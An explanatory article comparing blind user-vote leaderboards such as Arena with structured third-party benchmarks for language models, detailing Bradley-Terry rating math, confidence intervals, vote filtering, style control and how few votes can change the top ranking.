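# Blind user votes and structured third-party tests as measures of language model quality

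## Two ways of measuring a language model

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. Several hundred of them compete for users, and two kinds of public ranking compare them. An arena is a website where people read two answers from unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The largest is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A structured evaluation is a set of benchmarks (fixed tasks with a fixed scoring rule) that an outside body runs on many models under one published procedure. Evaluators often combine the scores into a single number called an index. The two kinds of ranking often put different models first.

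### One request, two routes

Suppose someone who wants to start a mobile dog-grooming business asks for a business plan.

On Arena, a user types a request in their own words. The site sets no prompts of its own, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defends this choice on the ground that free input brings in a varied set of questions from real use. Two unnamed models answer side by side. The user can keep chatting with both before voting for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The only criterion in Arena's *How It Works* is which answer "best fits your needs". The names appear after the vote, and votes cast once the user knows the names do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Each comparison is called a battle, and the site draws a new pair of models for the next one, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

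The voter may check whether the fuel costs in the plan add up, but nobody else does. Arena combines all the votes into one rating per language model with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that derives the odds of winning from the difference between two scores. A language model needs at least 1,000 votes before it goes on the leaderboard, under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

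In a structured evaluation, someone other than the would-be dog groomer chose the task months earlier. The benchmark closest to writing a business plan is AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), people with experience at firms such as Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months writing its 91 tasks, which call for work such as financial models and board presentations. For each task, the model receives hundreds of files, including emails, Slack threads and meeting transcripts, and some of them contradict each other. It works for up to 500 turns in a sealed computer without internet access and hands in finished files.

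Each response is then graded against a rubric, a written list of criteria that are each marked pass or fail in this test. For the grooming van, one criterion might require the break-even month to be based on the insurance quote from the March email, not the January quote it replaced. Even a well-presented plan would fail that criterion if it used the January figure. Claude Fable 5, the best model at the launch in June 2026, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

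AA-Briefcase also has language models compare pairs of submissions for depth of analysis and for presentation, so its headline number combines these comparisons with rubric scores. Other benchmarks for business work use only a rubric. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025) has 100 hidden cases for a management consultant's job, each with source documents and its own rubric. For *ProfBench* (2025), people with MBAs or equivalent experience wrote the criteria for consulting and finance, and people with doctorates wrote those for physics and chemistry. The strongest model at the time scored 65.9% on ProfBench.

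| | Arena | Structured evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the task | Any visitor, on the spot | Experts, in advance, and every model gets the same tasks |
| Who judges | The visitor who asked | A program, or a language model that applies the experts' criteria |
| By what criterion | Whatever the voter prefers | A known answer, a software test or a rubric |
| Kind of result | Relative: better or worse than other models | Mostly absolute: the share of tasks or checks passed |
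| Can anyone rerun it? | The arithmetic, but not the votes | Yes, whoever holds the tasks |

Arena fixes the form of the comparison and leaves the content open. In a structured evaluation nearly everything except the model's answer is fixed.

Arena ratings only measure how models compare with each other, so they would not change if every model made the same mistake about sales tax. A pass rate of 3%, by contrast, is informative even without another model to compare it with.

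Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its data, so outsiders can recompute ratings, but no one can repeat the voting with the same visitors asking the same questions. Only Artificial Analysis can repeat AA-Briefcase, because it keeps all 91 tasks private so that they do not leak into training data.

The two systems differ in two separate ways, which the table combines. Chiang and colleagues sort evaluations by whether the questions are fresh or fixed, and by whether responses are judged against a known answer or by preference. Arena uses fresh questions and preferences, while an ordinary benchmark uses fixed questions and known answers. Weekly programming contests combine fresh problems with solutions that a program can check, and MT-Bench combines fixed questions with preferences, using GPT-4 as the judge in place of people. So when Arena and an index disagree about a model, the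 cause may be the questions or the judging, and readers cannot tell which from the two totals alone.

### Where the two systems came from

Arena began in spring 2023 as a side project of LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues announced it in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) after one week of operation, with nine openly available models and 4,700 votes. Their own model, Vicuna-13b, ranked first. They used votes because many requests to a chat assistant are open-ended, and it is very hard to write a program that grades the answers. They did not treat votes as the only measure, and by June LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed each model's vote rating next to its scores on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

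The project had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. It moved to its own website that September, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In April 2025 LMArena announced that it was becoming a company and promised to stay neutral between developers. Zhang, in *LMArena*, names the founders as Anastasios Angelopoulos, Wei-Lin Chiang and Ion Stoica, all from Berkeley. The company took its present name, Arena, in late January 2026, when it reported an audience of more than 5 million people a month.

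Structured testing by outsiders is older than Arena. Stanford's HELM, which tests models on many academic tasks and several measures at once, appeared in 2022. Demand for outside testing arose largely because developers choose the settings for the benchmark scores they publish with each new model, and those settings affect the scores. When Google presented Gemini Ultra in December 2023, its headline score on MMLU was 90.0%, above the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Google's figure came from a procedure that drew 32 reasoned answers to each question. With the more usual prompt of five solved examples, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

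An outside evaluator removes this problem by running every model itself. Four names recur:

- Artificial Analysis is a company that tests models for capability, speed and price, and publishes the Intelligence Index.
- Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that runs benchmarks of its own and merges results from many others into a capabilities index.
- Vals AI is a company that tests models on professional work such as law, tax and finance, largely with private questions.
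- Scale AI, which began in data labelling, runs the SEAL leaderboards, which Zhang describes as expert-driven and aimed at governments and large companies.

Artificial Analysis tests models under similar but not identical conditions. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model gets the same instructions and no solved examples. But the company follows each developer's advice on temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, and lets each reasoning model write up to its own maximum length. Both exceptions are reasonable, since a setting that suits one model can badly hurt another's performance, but they let some of the developer's choices affect the third-party score.

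Conditions also include the harness, the software that gives a model its prompt, tools and limits and collects its answer. The harness hardly affects the score on a multiple-choice question, but on a task such as writing a business plan, the score depends on both the model and the harness. The AA-Briefcase harness supplies one tool for running code, cuts off any command after 20 minutes and grades only the files that the model formally submits.

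### Reliability

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement would give the same result. Chance affects both user votes and structured tests, because a different set of visitors might have voted, and a model may answer the same test question differently the second time.

Evaluators usually express this as a confidence interval, a range around an estimate that shows how far chance in the sample could have moved it. In a listing from November 2026, Arena gave the first model 1526 points, plus or minus 10, on 4,273 votes, and the second 1522, plus or minus 5, on 20,779 votes. The ranges overlap, so Arena lists both as possibly first, second or third. A model further down, with 153,897 votes, had a margin of only 2 points. Structured evaluations also have difficulty separating the top models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Claude Opus 5.5 by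 1811 to 1796, each with a margin of about 10.

A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. If most voters are programmers, a million more votes from programmers will narrow the interval but won't reduce the bias toward their preferences.

Judges are another source of variation. Chiang and colleagues randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, and had Berkeley graduate students judge the same answers blind, using a search engine to check facts. The original voters agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

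The contests were lopsided, which probably weakens that conclusion somewhat. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13b, one of its opponents, about 81% of the time, so a judge who always picked GPT-4-Turbo without reading the answers would have agreed with them about as often. Close contests, which decide the top of a leaderboard, are a harder test of agreement.

The same experiment included an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares the answers of other models. GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 76% to 81% of cases, about as often as the voters did. Such results are part of why LLM judges are now common in structured evaluation, along with their low cost and ability to run continuously. However, a judge may favour models from its own developer. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis divides the rubric checks among three judges from different developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google)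 and assigns each check to the same judge for every model. *ProfBench* reports that its grading can keep bias to at most 1% across three models from different providers.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which a number measures what people take it to measure, so it depends on the claim the number is used to support. Arena puts the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" above its text leaderboard, and the preferences of people chatting measure that almost directly. The same votes are indirect evidence of which model writes a plan that a bank would accept.

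Even for chat, some votes carry little information. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 135,634 Arena judgments from 2025 and found over 1,000 prompts that consisted only of a greeting. The two replies to "hi there" were often nearly identical, yet users picked a winner in 79% of these cases. Jung and colleagues consider these choices arbitrary. Some may reflect a real preference for one tone over another, though few leaderboard readers have that kind of preference in mind.

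A rubric gives credit only for what its writers thought to list, though *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for law and finance, argues that self-contained criteria keep grading objective and neutral as to style. The AA-Briefcase procedure also rules out conversation while the model works. A good human consultant given the grooming van task would ask about the budget before writing anything, but a model would gain nothing by doing so. On Arena, the user can answer the question before voting.

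### Comparing two rankings

One way to test a measure is to compare it with another. The standard tool is rank correlation (rho), a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how similarly two measures order the same models. A value of 1 means the same order, -1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. The common version is Spearman's. For n models with no ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two measures.

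Five models appear at the same effort setting in the top fifteen of both Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 and AA-Briefcase. Their ranks within this group of five are as follows.

| Model | Place by votes | Place on AA-Briefcase | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Muse Wonder | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

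The squares add up to 20, so rho = 1 − 120/120 = 0. This is weak evidence because only 10 Arena points separate the five models. At that gap, the first would win about 51% of votes against the last, so small chance variations could change their order. A sample that ran from the weakest models to the strongest could give a quite different correlation.

Even if the disagreement were well established, it would still be unclear which list was wrong, because "quality" has no agreed definition. The student experts in Berkeley disagreed with each other mostly on prompts that had no single right answer, where a judge could argue for either response. More broadly, Jung and colleagues point out that a leaderboard reflects its designer's priorities, which may differ from its readers'. For example, a lender wants a cash-flow table in the plan for the van, while the owner may want two encouraging pages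 to show a relative. Treating either list as the standard for the other would mean defining a good plan by AA-Briefcase's criteria or by the preferences of whoever happened to visit Arena.

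## How blind votes become a rating

Arena picks two models and collects a visitor's vote on their answers. It then discards unsuitable votes and fits a statistical model to the rest, which gives each language model a single rating. Choices at each step affect that rating.

### From a prompt to a usable vote

Pairing is only partly random. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of 30 April 2026, each public model usually has the same chance of selection, but Arena can raise the chance for new and leading models. Giving new models extra battles makes sense because they start with no votes. The rules also require at least one model in every battle to be publicly available, and both models in at least 20% of battles. In the remaining battles, one model can be unreleased and appear under a code name. Chiang and colleagues report that the original site also used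 an algorithm to choose which pairs to show.

Before the names appear, the visitor votes for one of the answers, a tie or "both are bad". A rating only compares models, so "both are bad" can only count as another kind of tie. Two useless business plans for the grooming van would affect the ratings the same way as two excellent ones.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. It has counted votes from these battles since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena ignores the battles that users skip, so every vote it counts from this source is a clear choice of one answer. These battles begin mid-conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder and to involve more coding.

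Arena then filters the votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the main filters, which date from 2025:

- Repeated prompts: for the most frequent prompts (the top 0.5%), the company keeps only a limited number of votes. This removes about 10% of all votes.
- Identity leaks: a language model looks for conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking its name. These make up less than 4% of votes.
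- Anomalous voters: since September 2025, the company has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.
- Self-battles: very rarely, a model meets itself because the site briefly serves it from two sources.

In January 2026 Arena began to apply its filters more consistently across all votes, and the rankings changed very little.

### From votes to rating points

In the Bradley-Terry model, on Arena's scale, the expected share of votes for model A against model B is

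P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

For example, Arena's text leaderboard in early August 2026 had one model at 1509 and another at 1496. The difference is 13 points, and 10^(−13/400) is 0.928, so the higher-rated model's expected share is 1/1.928, or 51.9%. A user who switched between them would hardly notice the difference.

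Arena finds the ratings by maximum likelihood. Any set of ratings implies a probability for each vote cast, and Arena chooses the set that makes all the votes together most probable. These probabilities depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model would not change them, and the overall level has to be set by convention. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that Arena multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and adds 1000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, a step they call purely cosmetic. (The multiplier of 400 applies to scores in base-10 logarithms, which the formula above requires. For scores in natural logarithms, it is 400/ln 10, or about 174.) Arena then shifts all the ratings so that one older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, has exactly 1114 points.

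The Elo system in chess uses the same formula but changes a player's rating after each game, by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was. Arena also did this until December 2023, when Chiang and colleagues switched to fitting all votes together. They reported that this gave significantly more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start at 1000 points, and one vote can move a rating by at most 32. Model A wins the first vote and model B wins the second. B finishes about 3 points ahead, because it won when A was already the slight favourite. If B had won first and A second, A would finish ahead. Fitting the ratings to both votes at once gives the models equal ratings in either order.

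Giving recent games more influence is useful for chess players, whose strength changes over the years. A released language model usually stays the same, so an old vote is about as informative as a new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a score updated after each game adapts to changing conditions but never settles, while a fit to all the data settles on the true value if there is one. Such a fit does not adapt by itself, but the set of votes it uses can be changed. In July 2026, for example, Arena updated Claude Fable 5's scores in four of its arenas to include only votes from 1 July onwards.

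Fitting all the ratings together also uses indirect evidence. If A gets 60% of votes against B, and B gets 60% against C, the odds multiply to give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should get 69% against C even if the two have never been compared. Arena depends heavily on this indirect evidence because the 427 models on its November leaderboard form about 91,000 possible pairs, and its 9.2 million votes average only about 100 per pair.

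**Ties.** Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that enters each win or loss into the fit as two matches with the same result, and each tie as one win and one loss. A record of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties therefore comes to 60%, a lead of 70 points. Without the ties, it would be 62.5%, a lead of 89 points.

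The expected share of 51.9% in the August example includes half of the ties. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that 35% of votes between unrelated models in 2023 and 2024 were ties. At that rate, in 1,000 battles between the two models, the one rated 1509 would win about 344, the one rated 1496 would win about 306, and 350 would be ties.

Some pairs of models are compared far more often than others, because new models get extra battles and retired models get none. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pair appears. According to Arena's policy, this keeps ratings unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are.

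If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, uneven sampling would make some ratings less precise but would not bias them. Weighting makes a real difference only when a model does better against some opponents than its rating implies. Suppose opponents B and C have the same fixed rating, and model A gets 60% in 9,000 battles with B but only 50% in 1,000 battles with C. Counting all battles equally gives A 59%, a lead of 63 rating points. Giving the two pairings equal weight gives A 55%, a lead of 35 points. Both figures describe the votes correctly, but the second better measures how A does against a typical opponent because it doesn't depend on how often Arena showed each pair.

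Reweighting makes the ratings less precise, because it gives more influence to pairings with few votes, where chance matters more. LMArena observed wider confidence intervals and expected more ties in the rankings as a result.

Arena can also add terms to the equation for circumstances that affect votes. In the battles that begin mid-conversation, it found that the answer on the left had an advantage, as did models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Each advantage now has its own coefficient, so the extra wins do not raise the models' ratings. Style control works the same way for length and formatting.

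### How precise a rating is

The standard error of a rating (the typical size of its chance error) can be derived approximately from the standard error of the model's vote share. For a model with 1,000 battles, no ties, and equally strong opponents whose ratings are known exactly, the standard error of the vote share is √(0.5 × 0.5/1000) ≈ 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points.

A vote share of p corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)). The slope of this curve is 400/(ln 10 × p(1 − p)), which is 695 at p = 0.5, or about 7 rating points per percentage point of vote share. A standard error of 0.0158 in the vote share therefore becomes 695 × 0.0158, or about 11 rating points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times that in each direction, or about ±22 points.

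For n votes, the standard error is about 347/√n, so halving it takes four times as many votes. Readers can check the formula against the November 2026 listing.

| Votes | Margin from the formula | Margin that Arena published |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±21.5 | |
| 4,273 | ±10.4 | ±10 |
| 20,779 | ±4.7 | ±5 |
| 153,897 | ±1.7 | ±2 |

The agreement is closer than expected from such simple assumptions. Ties make real votes less variable than the formula assumes, but lopsided battles carry less information, the opponents' ratings are uncertain, and reweighting adds noise. These errors seem to roughly cancel out.

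The first row shows the minimum number of votes a model needs to appear on the leaderboard. Its margin of ±22 points is more than twice the 10 points that separated the five leading models compared in the previous section. Most models have more than the minimum number of votes before they appear. Since July 2026, Arena has also shown automatic estimates, called AutoEval scores, while votes accumulate.

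*Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its public ranking software, calculates such intervals for a set of votes from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a margin of ±6.5 points, while an earlier preview of it has ±16, about what the formula gives for 1,800 votes. LMArena used to calculate its intervals by bootstrapping, which meant drawing many random samples from the votes, refitting the ratings each time and looking at how much they varied. In July 2025 it switched to a direct formula, which gave nearly the same intervals with much less computation.

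The published margins may still be somewhat too narrow. Huang and colleagues point out that bootstrap intervals rely on votes being independent, but the same person can vote on several prompts. In the 2023–2024 votes, Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 times as much variance as a Bradley-Terry model with independent votes would produce. If that factor applied to the ratings, the intervals would need to be about 30% wider. For votes from 2025, the factor was 1.13, which would widen the intervals by about 6%.

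**Raw rank and rank spread.** Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's position when all models are sorted by rating, without ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst positions that are compatible with the confidence intervals. Arena defines them as follows:

- Best rank = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- Worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

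Here is an invented example with three models.

| Model | Rating | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1520 | 1510 to 1530 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1505 | 1495 to 1515 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1490 | 1480 to 1500 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and C are tied by that rule, since either could be second. But A's whole interval is above C's, so the votes show that A has the higher rating. The intervals are therefore better than the rank spreads for comparing two particular models.

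Two models may differ even if their intervals overlap. For the models rated 1509 and 1496, the intervals would stop overlapping at about 11,000 votes each. A direct statistical test of the 13-point difference would need only about 5,500 votes each, because two independent ratings are unlikely to be at opposite ends of their ranges.

### Where one score per model fails

All of this assumes that one score per model is enough to predict every pairing. In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu described a problem with such an assumption, using two recordings of the same piece of music. They differ in only a few details, so listeners comparing them will mostly choose the slightly better one. When listeners compare either recording with something completely different, personal taste matters much more and the slight advantage much less, so a single score per recording can't describe both situations.

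Language models often have near-copies of this kind. Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, to test whether the same thing happens. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as versions of one model, different sizes from one generation, other models from one lab, or unrelated. They then gave each kind of pair a multiplier k:

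log-odds that A beats B = k × (score of A − score of B).

Unrelated pairs have k = 1. A higher k means that votes are more one-sided than the two scores imply. With k = 1.37, an expected win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

| Relation | Pairs in 2023–2024 | k, ties dropped | k, ties as half wins | k in 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
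| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 votes that were not ties. Their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%. These percentages correspond to rating leads of about 105 and 73 points.

The effect is fairly well established for the older votes. The 95% intervals for the three main multipliers are 1.20 to 1.76, 1.14 to 1.34 and 1.01 to 1.19. Comparing direct and indirect results, without estimating multipliers, gives similar figures. The many votes that new models get soon after launch do not explain the pattern. Excluding each model's first four weeks raises the multiplier for versions to 1.64, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other show no such effect. The 2025 votes are weaker evidence. Together they depart from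 the Bradley-Terry prediction, but each multiplier on its own is compatible, or nearly so, with no effect.

The column that counts ties as half wins is the most relevant to readers of Arena's leaderboard, because Arena counts ties that way. The multipliers are smaller in that column because related models tie more often. Visitors called a tie in 44% of battles between versions of one model, 43% between sizes of one model, and 35% between unrelated models. When visitors did pick a winner, their votes were more one-sided between related models than between unrelated ones.

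Similar answers probably explain part of this. In the 2025 votes, pairs of models with similar wording had more decisive results, and once Bakshi and colleagues took wording into account, family labels added almost nothing, though they still helped in the 2024 data. In both datasets, similarity of wording or formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning. Alternatively, voters may differ in how much they like something that related models have in common, such as a chatty tone. These differences would affect battles against unrelated models but cancel out between related ones. Arena's data cannot separate the two explanations.

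Bakshi and colleagues also tested a correction that adds six numbers to the fit, with one multiplier for the score difference and one for the frequency of ties in each of the three relations. On votes held back from the fit, the ordinary scores made the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero, and the correction roughly halved this error. Most of the improvement in predicting votes came from the ties. When they set the correction using older votes and applied it to newer models, the gain in predicting winners was too small to establish.

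The correction barely changes the leaderboard order on the 2023–2024 votes. The corrected and original ratings have a rank correlation of 0.9999, and no two related models swap places. Ratings change by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most. About 89% of votes are between unrelated models, so votes between related models have little influence on the ratings.

The problem therefore mainly affects developers who want to know whether a new version beats the old one. Direct votes between the two versions measure this better than ratings do. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many were collected.

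### How few votes decide first place

Even if a single score described each model perfectly, the top position could depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the ratings to confirm the change. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the approach to reversed and added votes.

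In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, removing two specific votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from first place to second, behind GPT-4-0125-preview. The table shows how many votes or games it took to change the leader in several datasets, including two from sport.

| Dataset | Size | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
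|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | not tested | not tested |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Both methods search by approximation and can miss a smaller set, so each figure is an upper limit on the number needed. This helps explain why the two studies differ, especially for WebDev Arena. Reversing a vote often has about twice the effect of removing it, because it replaces a loss with a win.

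GPT-4-0125-preview unexpectedly lost both of the crucial Arena votes. One voter asked how to make an installable Python package and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, a much weaker model. The other asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. When Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it chose GPT-4's answer each time. Such upsets have an unusually large influence on the ratings because the fit gave them a low probability.

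A rough calculation shows why such results are expected. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, including a loss in a battle it had a 90% chance of winning. Removing that vote raises its rating by about 0.9 × 695/5,000, or an eighth of a point. Removing two such votes raises it by a quarter of a point, while the standard error of the rating is about 5 points. If removing two votes changes the leader, the two models were already practically tied. Removing about 40 well-chosen votes, less than 1% of the model's total, would erase even a lead as large as the standard error.

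Huang and colleagues' checks support this explanation. When they took the runner-up out of the Arena data, which left the leader's closest rival further behind, they had to remove 38 votes instead of two to change the leader. When they took out the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. Top basketball teams are also close together, and the NBA ranking was about as fragile as Arena's.

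Removing votes at random has much less effect than removing carefully chosen ones. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, and repeated this 100 times. The leader stayed first in 77 runs. In each of the other datasets, the leader stayed first every time.

Rankings that take confidence intervals into account are harder to change, though still not very hard. Removing 29 of the Arena votes changed which models shared first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to move ahead with no overlap between the two models' intervals. Across their datasets, this took on average 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of the two ratings.

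MT-Bench was the most stable of the language model rankings. Huang and colleagues think this is likely due to its expert voters and carefully written questions. The ranking was also fairly stable with a language model as the judge, where it took 40 of 2,400 judgments to change the leader, so the experts can't be the whole explanation. MT-Bench also compares only six models, which makes close contests at the top less likely than in a ranking of 64.

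Much of the order below first place is stable when individual votes change. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed the 30 Arena votes that would disturb the whole ranking most, less than 1% of all pairs of models changed order. Deleting the most influential model along with all its battles, about 6% of the votes, had a much larger effect: it moved 28 other models, one by 10 places, and changed five of the top ten. Arena regularly retires models but keeps their past battles in the fit, because those votes still help to rate the remaining models.

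## What voters respond to, and how their standards differ and change

The Bradley-Terry fit treats each vote as evidence that one answer was better than another. But voters also respond to an answer's length, layout and tone, and they differ in what they want. Arena corrects for some of these influences, but it can only correct for those that someone has measured.

### Length and formatting

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high on Arena, while Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that length and formatting explained part of this. It introduced style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry fit:

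log-odds that A beats B = (ln 10/400) × (R_A − R_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, lists and bold text. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each z starts as

(f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B),

where f is the number of tokens, headers, lists or bold passages in an answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens make little difference to an answer of 500 (20/1,020 = 0.02) but double an answer of 20 (20/60 = 0.33). The difference is then rescaled so that one unit equals one standard deviation across all battles. The fit estimates the four coefficients (γ) and the ratings together.

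| Feature | Coefficient in 2024 | Rating points per standard deviation | Expected share between otherwise equal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 56.2% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 50.5% |

The last two columns are calculated from the formula. For example, a coefficient of 0.249 equals 0.249 × 400/ln 10, or 43 points. Suppose one model writes a 900-token plan for the grooming van and an equally good model writes a 600-token plan. The proportional difference in length is 0.2. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the longer plan gains about 29 points and should win 54% of votes.

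Formatting matters less than length. Answers with lists also tend to be longer, so the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the fit.

When the fit included all four terms, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

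The coefficients depend on the models, the voters and the task. *RSI Arena* ran blind comparisons of newly trained models in October 2026, in which the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Lists (0.294) and bold text (0.223) had larger coefficients than length (0.169) in the first round, but length had the largest (0.394) in the second. The rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes, so the estimates are imprecise. LMArena found in August 2025 that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat, so it went back to uncorrected ratings on its search leaderboard while it studied those effects.

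### Whether style is a bias

The main argument for treating style as a bias is that users can easily change it. Anyone can ask a model for a shorter answer or for plain text, but asking a weak model to reason better doesn't help much. Developers can also change style easily, so if longer answers win votes, they can raise a model's rating without improving the content of its answers.

Arena asks visitors which answer best fits their needs, and a longer answer may contain more of what they wanted. Headers and lists can also make a business plan easier to use. On this view, correcting for style removes part of the quality that the votes are supposed to measure.

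Voters don't give reasons, so *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to infer them for 18,319 Arena votes, all from single-turn English conversations in which the voter picked a winner. GPT-4o listed clarity as a reason in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. This suggests that many voters like long answers for their detail, though some like short ones.

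To check these reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 paid raters 20 comparisons each and asked why the original voter might have preferred the winning answer. The raters selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. However, GPT-4o's reasons and the raters' choices were both guesses, made with the winning answer already known. An answer can look thorough to a voter who hasn't read all of it.

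The length correction can also be statistically biased. The fit can separate length from a model's strength because the same model writes longer answers in some battles than in others, but these differences in length aren't random. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where the model works through the steps, which may make the answer both longer and better. The fit then attributes votes for better reasoning to length, and the correction penalises models that explain their work. The coefficient could also understate how much voters like length itself, if models ramble on questions they can't answer.

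To test the effect of length, a researcher could take one answer, produce a longer version with the same content, and show visitors one or the other at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

Until then, the uncorrected rating is best read as a prediction of votes on answers as the models normally write them, which is useful to someone who will offer a chatbot with its default settings. The corrected rating is best read as a prediction of votes on answers with the same length and formatting, which is more useful to a company that will specify the format.

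### Tone, flattery and confidence

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tested whether tone and emojis also affected votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

These raw win rates overstate the effect of tone, because models that write cheerfully may also differ in other ways. In a fit that included ratings, length and formatting, the coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for a negative tone to 0.029 for a very positive one, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero. Even so, controlling for tone and emojis as well as style lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the rankings and raised Claude 3.7.

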